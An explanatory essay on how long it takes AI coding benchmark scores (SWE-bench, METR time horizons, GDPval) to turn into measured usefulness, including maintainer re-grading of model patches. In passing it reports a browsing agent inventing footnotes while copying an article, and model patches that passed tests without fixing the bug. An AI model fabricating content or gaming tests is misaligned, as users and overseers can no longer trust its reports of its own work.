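# Does the lag between AI benchmark scores and usefulness in software predict progress in other fields?

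## What the lag is and how it can be measured

Companies that build AI models report their progress mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. Software has many benchmarks because a computer can check much of a programmer's work by running it. A good score does not show whether a model is useful to people who do the work for a living. To measure usefulness, researchers have to compare how those people work with and without AI.

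The lag is the time between a strong benchmark result in a field and measured usefulness to people in that field. In early 2025, for example, the best models resolved about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, then the standard software benchmark. But a trial by the research organisation METR, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI help, found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

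If lags follow a pattern, scores in other fields help predict when AI will become useful there, including to people who mean harm. AI companies already have to make this kind of inference. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

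### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a screened set of 500 of these tasks and includes the text of one that the screeners thought sound.

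The task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had given the function `kernS` the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the program had crashed because a variable named `kern` was "referenced before assignment". Python raises this error when a program uses a variable before giving it a value, so some path through `kernS` skips the assignment. The model gets the user's report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It has to find that path, fix it and submit the changed code, known as a patch.

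An automated grader then checks the patch by running a set of tests that the model never sees. The new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the old code and must pass on the new. Other tests, which passed before the fix, must still pass to show that the patch broke nothing else. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's own version of the benchmark, in which the model can run commands and edit files but has no network access. Epoch also deletes the later history of the project so that the model cannot look up the human solution.

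Hidden tests grade each patch and nobody reads it, so a clumsy repair can score as well as a neat one, and a correct repair sometimes scores nothing. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue described a setting that the program ignored. To pass the hidden test, a repair had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one developer saw a serious flaw. The final set has 500 tasks, most of them small. The screeners judged that 196 would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

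### Uplift, score gap and lag

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a job takes a developer 60 minutes with a search engine and the usual editor, and 45 minutes with AI added, the uplift is a time saving of 25%. Uplift can be negative, as in the METR trial. Measuring it requires comparing how people do real work with and without AI. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, compares SWE-bench with a 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues, in which 26 engineers kept detailed logs of their work on real projects with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The engineers saved about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it. They saved the most on documentation, and much less on complex work than on repetitive work. Reiter suspects that the figure is inflated, because people may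 work differently when they know they are being studied. Still, the study covered debugging, documentation and code quality, while SWE-bench checks one property of one kind of task.

The score gap is the difference, at one date, between a model's benchmark score and its score by a practitioner's standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If a model scores 60% on the benchmark and half of its passing patches are unacceptable, it scores about 30% by the maintainers' standard, and the score gap is 30 points. The gap would be smaller if the tests had also wrongly rejected some good patches. METR adds that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

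The lag is a length of time:

lag = date of measured usefulness − date of the strong benchmark result

The gap is measured in points and the lag in months, so converting one to the other requires knowing how fast scores rise. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months, about 7 points a month. If scores by the practitioners' standard rose that fast, later models would make up a 30-point shortfall in a little over four months. At one point a month, it would take two and a half years. Even a gap of zero would not prove uplift, since people still have to learn when to hand over a task and how to check the results.

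### Software scores from 2021 to late 2026

HumanEval, released in 2021, was the usual software benchmark before SWE-bench. BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, by the Google engineer Satish Chandra, describes its tasks as coding puzzles that people might practice for job interviews but don't do in their daily work. HumanEval is now saturated, meaning that top models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

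SWE-bench left more room for improvement, since the best systems resolved 20% of the original set in early August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new Verified set, compared with 16% of the original. Reiter's post, from January 2025, gives 48.9% as an example of a current score, but warns that it might mean anything from 20% to 60% because people run the test differently. The top score was 74.9% by about August 2025 and 80.9% six months later, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. In June 2026 the comparison site behind LMMarketCap's *Claude Fable 5 Review* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95%.

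The last of these numbers is hard to trust as a measure of ability. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model that solved every other task in the set and none of those 82 would score about 84%. To reach 95%, it would have to pass at least 57 of them through luck, good guessing or memory. Memory is plausible because the fixes are public and models train on public code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one task from Django, a web framework, reproduced the human fix, including the replacement of a single `$` by `\Z` in the rule for valid usernames. So by early 2026 SWE-bench Verified had probably stopped separating the best models, at scores well below 100%.

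OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July 2026 the best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these flaws helped the models, because the tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

Later benchmarks mostly use tasks written for the purpose, and several grade more than whether the code runs. FrontierCode, built at the coding company Cognition, grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). One of its tasks calls for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the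 patch fails because the warning would be split between two places if somebody later changed where the function prints. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues had engineers write change requests for projects they knew, and kept the ones that were hard for current models. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very large jobs, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language (Epoch AI, *FrontierSWE (v2)*). The small test in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the latest scores for FrontierCode and FrontierSWE.

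| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score, September to November 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 newly written tasks, graded on behaviour | 72.3% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 jobs, up to 20 hours each | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Anthropic |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 hard change requests, partial credit | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Patches graded for whether they could be merged | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Anthropic |
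| Real-SWE | 10 tasks in private company code | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Specific Labs |

How good a model looks depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within a point of each other on DeepSWE, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE Claude scores 67.3% and DeepSeek between 32% and 34%. The scoring rule matters about as much. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earn between 32% and 40% with partial credit, but fewer than 4% of their runs solve a task completely. The new benchmarks also don't replace a practitioner's judgment of everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

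### Where a lag starts, where it ends, and for whom

Measuring the lag requires choosing a starting point, which could be a score threshold, human parity or saturation. A score threshold is the easiest to date, but it is arbitrary. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of one third of tasks solved puts the start in August 2024, three quarters puts it about a year later, and 80% puts it up to 18 months later. If the end date is fixed, a later start shortens the lag by the same amount. Human parity seems less arbitrary, but it requires a human score, and for SWE-bench Verified OpenAI said only that it expected a typical engineer to score below 100%. Saturation usually becomes clear in hindsight, after an audit. All three also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and practice needed to get a model's best work. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early set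 of tools and 28.3% with a later one.

The end of the lag is harder to date. Practitioners' own reports come quickly, but people misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Changes in output, such as more finished software per developer, show a real-world change, but it can have causes other than AI. A randomized trial with a positive result isolates the effect of AI, but trials are slow. Newer models may be out before the results are published, so the lag should be measured to the date when participants did the work, not the publication date.

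The lag can even be negative if its end point is lenient enough. Pandey and colleagues reported their savings in 2024, when the best systems resolved a fifth of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. Someone who accepts engineers' logs as proof of usefulness, and counts only a score of at least 50% as strong, would have to conclude that usefulness came before the benchmark result. Most people who speak of a software lag have a stricter end point in mind, such as a measured gain for experienced developers on code they know well.

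The lag depends on who uses the model, so a single field can have a short lag for novices and a long one for experts. A newcomer to a software project spends hours finding out where things are, and a model that reads the whole codebase in minutes can save much of that time. A maintainer already knows where things are, and may lose more time checking the model's work than the model saves. In biology and cybersecurity, novices may matter more, since one fear is that AI will let people without training do what now takes an expert.

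Some lags have no end date yet. If a model did well on a benchmark in January 2025, and by December 2026 no study had shown that it or its successors help anyone in the field, then the lag is longer than 23 months by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a value censored, as are survival times in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. Leaving out censored lags biases the average downward, because long lags are the most likely to be unfinished. If three fields have lags of 6 months, 12 months and more than 24 months, the two completed lags average 9 months, but all three average more than 14. If an early trial finds no uplift and a later one does, the lag ended somewhere between the two trials. We can learn very little about the lag in a field where nobody has run a trial, because AI may have been useful there for a year without anyone measuring it.

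### Time horizons

Percentages from different benchmarks do not share a scale, and each benchmark runs out as models improve. METR researchers proposed a measure that avoids part of this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

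Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. By then, the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024 on.

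If the doubling time is steady, a difference in difficulty can be converted into a delay. If a model had to handle tasks eight times longer than its measured horizon before experienced developers gained from it, the lag would be three doublings, or about 21 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The factor of eight is only an illustration, and measuring the real one requires uplift studies.

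METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's horizon by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon means even odds of success on average across two-hour tasks, but the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come mostly from contractors new to the code, so METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the project for years would need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear goals that a program can check.

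The time horizon metric has also saturated. METR's task set has too few long tasks to determine the time horizons of the strongest models, and since May 2026 METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

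## Why scores can run ahead of usefulness

The lag also occurs outside software. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. Because the collection includes only disappointments, it can't show how often good scores do lead to usefulness.

Researchers have proposed several causes of the lag, and they imply different lags in different fields. If slow experiments hold biologists back, the lag should be much shorter in mathematics than in biology. If people haven't learned to use AI yet, the lag should shrink in every field as they practice. A forecast for law or cybersecurity therefore depends on which causes mattered most in software.

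### Searching under the streetlight

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho argues that AI researchers pick tidy tasks with a clear end point because they need tests that they can run automatically, quickly and often. A lot of paid work isn't like that. A study of benchmarks for AI agents found that together they covered only 56.5% of work activities, according to a newsletter's summary, *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*.

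Ho's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and include preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best model matched or beat the human in 74% of comparisons. Yet Ho saw only muted effects on the economy.

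Ho then gave AI agents three jobs from Epoch's own office. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, and after about forty comments Ho would still rather have started from scratch. ChatGPT's browsing agent was asked to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, and it made up the footnotes. Ho had chosen difficult jobs and spent at most an hour on each, so another user might have got more out of the same models. Still, when Hong tested newer models nine months later, none met Epoch's standard either.

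Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, defended benchmarks on Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026. He argued that a high score shows that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong when they infer much more. High scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed that models could answer such questions, but not how much they would help a working scientist. Burnham added that coding agents have become useful even for tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmark ones. The remedy is to pick benchmark tasks that matter in themselves, such as unsolved problems that mathematicians want solved.

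Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks are worth having, but said that models keep turning out less useful than their scores had led people to expect. In 2020, he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy far more than such models did. For forecasting, the consistent direction of the error matters more than whether the benchmark or its readers were at fault, because forecasters can correct for an error that always goes one way if its size is fairly stable.

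If the streetlight argument is right, lags should be long where a program can check little of the work, as in management or much of law, and short in mathematics, where checking is often easy. Part of this difference comes from the models themselves, because companies can train a model more easily on tasks that they can grade. Ho expects slower progress in writing than in coding partly because it is hard to measure whether a model's prose has improved.

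### Missing context

GDPval is an awkward example of the streetlight problem because human experts grade it, spending over an hour on each comparison. Its tasks are tidy mainly because the instructions and files provide whatever the model needs and can't look up. To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find certain data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and often failed to work out the missing context.

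SWE-bench omits details that employees learn over months of work. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists some, including private code libraries that the model has never seen and a team's own conventions. A model that is excellent with Django might be mediocre with an internal framework that looks like Django but works differently. If missing context is the main cause of the lag between scores and usefulness, the lag should be long for experts on old projects and for lawyers with long-standing clients, and short for freelance jobs with a full written brief. AI should also help newcomers before veterans, because newcomers lack the context too.

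How this handicap affects the lag depends on whether it stays constant. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that a "messiness tax" may divide the length of task models can handle by a fixed number. In that case the lag is also fixed, as long as time horizons keep doubling at the same pace. For example, Ho reports that when models have to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grow about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so screen-based work would trail by about three years.

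### The cost of checking

Suppose that a task takes M minutes by hand. With AI, a person spends a minutes writing the prompt and r minutes reviewing the result. The result is good with probability p, and if it isn't, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is:

T = a + r + (1 − p)M

AI saves time only if T is less than M, which requires p to exceed (a + r)/M. For a 60-minute task with 10 minutes of prompting and 20 of review, the threshold is 0.5. A model that succeeds 70% of the time cuts the average to 48 minutes. At 35% the average is 69 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without AI. A model's success rate could double from 20% to 40% and using it would still lose time on this task. If a 25-minute task needed the same prompting and review, even a model that always succeeded would take longer than working without AI.

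Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval but left out the prompting time. They estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which puts the threshold at about 27%.

| Model | Rated better than the expert's work | Speedup if nobody checks | Speedup with review and redone failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
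| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the formula treats any output that didn't beat the expert's as a failure. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If people redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, GPT-5's speedup would be about 2.2 times. So a field's lag depends on how good the work has to be, as well as on the model. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if every output were perfect, GPT-5 could speed up this work by at most about 3.6 times, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one.

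The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a model in which workers choose how thoroughly to check, then redo only the errors they find. Checking less saves time but lets more mistakes through. In an experiment that Lijo re-analyses, management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but 60% got it right. By Lijo's estimate, the time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

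As models improve, checking time falls more slowly than their scores suggest. Lijo models a reviewer who takes five minutes on average to find an error when a draft contains one. If mistakes are serious enough, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves this reviewer about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves about another 11.5 minutes. If an undetected mistake wastes ten hours, the reviewer should stop checking drafts only once fewer than about 0.85% of them contain an error. To be 95% sure of that, the reviewer would need 352 checked drafts with no errors.

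Lags should therefore be long where review is slow and mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine and law, even at very high scores. They should be shorter where results are easy to check, as in hacking, where an attacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked. But *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that in unfamiliar work people still have to specify what they want, even when a program can easily check the answer.

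### Errors that compound over steps

A model can do each step of a job well and still fail at the whole job. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step job with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. To complete nine out of ten such jobs, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) turned this idea into a forecast. He assumed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its time horizon is the half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. If horizons double every seven months, models reach 80% reliability at a given task length about one year after they reach 50%, 90%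 after about two years, and 99% after about four. The lag in a field would then depend on how reliable its work has to be.

METR's measurements suggest slightly longer delays. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which implies a delay of 14 to 18 months. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that the rate falls as a task goes on, but shows that time-horizon curves can't establish this either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones.

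Zhao's own experiments tested whether a step stays equally hard when the task gets longer. Two open models did two versions of a task, one with twice as many steps as the other, and a program could check each step. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared, when the task was longer. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that multiplying success rates from short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

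Agents can sometimes correct their own errors, which makes them more likely to finish a long task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents doing web tasks recovered from 66 of 201 errors without help. If a model repaired a third of its errors in the 20-step example, its chance of finishing would rise from 36% to about 50%. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and in many runs never got back on track after the first one.

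Because errors compound, lags should be long for long jobs that nobody can check halfway, such as a laboratory procedure whose result appears only at the end. Compounding matters much less to someone who can retry easily and needs only one success, as is true of many attackers. Three independent attempts with a 36% chance each would produce at least one success 74% of the time, but real attempts are less independent. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

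### Work that AI does not speed up

Even a reliable model speeds up only the part of a job that people give it. If that part is a share f of the working time, and AI makes it s times faster, the speedup of the whole job is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole. If AI doubles the speed of 30% of a job, the whole job goes about 1.18 times faster. If AI does that 30% instantly, the whole job goes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times faster, and further progress on the same tasks can't raise that limit.

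When AI takes over a task, people move on to other work, and something else then limits how much they get done. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording. Brand and Burnham similarly expect planning, delegation and checking to take up a growing share of office work.

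The bottleneck explanation predicts long lags in biology, where cells take days to grow however good the plan is, and in legal work that waits on courts. It predicts shorter lags in mathematics and much of cybersecurity, which have fewer physical steps. It also predicts that the apparent lag will depend on what researchers measure. A trial that times a single task could show a large speedup years before the field as a whole produces noticeably more.

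### Training aimed at the benchmark

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI companies have reason to target benchmarks because buyers compare models by their scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now use the benchmarks they highlight in release announcements more to tell a story of progress than to measure it consistently. Microsoft's article argues that training on tasks similar to the benchmarks makes scores rise faster than real results with each generation, though it gives no measurements. If so, the lag would grow, whereas a constant messiness tax would keep it fixed.

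Some evidence suggests the gains are broader than this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, even across fields. Models have also improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has kept secret, so companies probably didn't train for it. But the shared rise could also mean companies buy training data for every field at once, and Epoch leaves the question open.

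If companies mainly train their models to score well on benchmarks, the gap between scores and usefulness should be largest on old and famous benchmarks, and models should score lower on fresh or private tasks. Scores would be more trustworthy in a field without a famous benchmark, but the lag might not be any shorter, because companies would also have less reason to improve their models there.

### Slow users and slow organizations

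Even a capable model may help little until people learn to use it. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to convert documents to images so that it could inspect the layout. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its output this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A user who found these instructions by trial and error would have seen that improvement without a new model.

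If inexperience is the main cause, the first fields to adopt AI should have the longest lags, and later fields should benefit from habits and tools developed elsewhere. Experts should also gain more from AI with practice, so a trial that lasts an afternoon would underestimate their eventual gains.

Organizations also have to learn to use AI. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that gains depend on who sets the rules for AI use, what employees have an incentive to do, and whether managers can change their targets. They don't estimate how much each factor matters, but they cite a field study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for the least skilled workers. Support conversations are short and fairly self-contained, so most of the other causes would also predict an early benefit there.

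Electricity is the best-known precedent for slow organizational change. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories benefited from electric power. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work.

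Such changes can make a useful technology look useless for a while. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that companies spend money and working hours on training and new procedures, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are reorganizing and too high later, when the effort produces results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions limit how fast AI spreads, especially where mistakes endanger lives.

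The comparison with factories is a poor guide to how long an AI lag will last. A factory owner had to replace machinery and often the building, while an office worker can start using a new model on the day it comes out. But hospitals and courts still have to change their procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If the lag has organizational causes, it should be long in medicine and law, and short for freelancers and small companies.

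### Lags of capability and lags of adoption

The lag has two parts that need different forecasts. The capability lag lasts until there is a model that would help a practiced user with good tools. The adoption lag runs from then until people in the field benefit. AI companies can shorten the capability lag by building models that handle missing context and long jobs better. The adoption lag depends mostly on how quickly people and institutions change, so we can learn little about it by extrapolating benchmark scores.

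Trials can help show why usefulness lags behind scores. If experienced users get no faster with AI on realistic tasks, the AI probably isn't capable enough yet. If they do get faster but their field produces no more than before, the likely reasons are slow adoption or a bottleneck elsewhere. If people who have barely used AI get no faster, the cause could be either a weak model or their lack of practice.

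The distinction matters most for misuse. A lone attacker doesn't need a hospital's approval, a new job description or a reviewer's signature, and may not care about mistakes that would ruin a company. Attackers still have to learn to use the model, and biological attacks also require laboratory work. But most of what delays adoption in an established profession would not slow them down, so dangerous use could come well before the same model measurably affects a profession's productivity.

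## Benchmark work re-graded by practitioners

Trials take months, but researchers can study the capability lag more quickly by asking practitioners to re-grade work that a program has already graded. The models, tasks and answers stay the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from the grading standard. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because nobody has to change how they work.

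### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR published an experiment of this kind on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI had already run five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these tasks, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches.

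The reviews took place on GitHub, in a copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which made the review more lenient toward the models' patches than a real one.

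Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, to measure how much of the rejection was noise. The maintainers accepted 68% of these human patches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers graded their patches than when tests did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted figure is better if the maintainers were simply inconsistent, and equally so with human and model patches. If they rejected the old human patches because standards have since risen, the unadjusted figure is closer to how they would judge a model's patch today. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in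 pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference may be due to that person's strictness.

Many of the maintainers' rejections of human patches must have concerned small things, because they rated those patches about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. To check whether minor objections explained the models' lower scores, METR counted a patch as a success whenever the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

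Tests can also reject good work, which would make the gap smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that one of its models kept failing.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now worked and fell short only on code quality, because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker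 than Anthropic's models. A yes-or-no verdict hides some of this progress because a broken patch and a working but clumsy one both score zero, even though a developer would much rather start from the clumsy one.

These data can't settle whether the gap between the maintainers' scores and the test scores is constant or grows as companies train for the benchmark. METR estimates that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error of 5.5 makes this weak evidence. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

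The models had no chance to revise their work, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what they can do. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints about quality. The experiment shows how far a test score overstates a model's unaided first attempt, and a user may be able to fix some of the shortfall with ten minutes of instructions.

### Harder tasks and stricter reviewers

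Models did worse in an earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 tasks from the trial in which AI had slowed developers down. The tasks came from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the SWE-bench patches in the later experiment. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, counting an emoji built from several codes as one.

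Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not do its main job correctly.

Four patches are a small sample: if half of all test-passing patches deserved to be merged, as the later experiment suggests, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of all four failing. The tasks were also larger than in the later experiment, and the reviewers counted missing tests as faults, which the later experiment's maintainers ignored. Missing tests alone don't explain the result, because every patch had at least two other faults. Mature projects like these also have stricter standards for tidy code and documentation than most software, and METR gave the model only basic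 tools.

The reviewers also estimated how long each patch would take to repair. The patches that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, and all 15 together averaged 42, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. A developer who needs 78 minutes to do the job from scratch could therefore save time even with a failed patch. Yet the developers in the trial lost time with AI, probably partly because they had to find the faults themselves in the middle of a task, while the reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human solution. METR also describes the repair estimates as very rough. Still, a patch that no maintainer would merge may save a developer time, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a model is useless.

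### From a score gap to months

METR also calculated time horizons for the March 2026 experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR did not convert this difference into a lag, but the models' release dates allow a rough calculation.

By the tests alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 4 minutes in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 31 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon grew exponentially between those dates, it passed 8 minutes in about September 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard in September 2025, so the lag was about a year. Without assuming exponential growth, the lag could be anywhere from 7 to 15 months. The last column below repeats the calculation for the other models.

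| Model | Released | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Calculated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 min | 2 min | no earlier model to compare |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 min | 6 min | 6 to 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 min | 4 min | 11 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 min | 2 min | more than 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 min | 8 min | 12 to 13 months |

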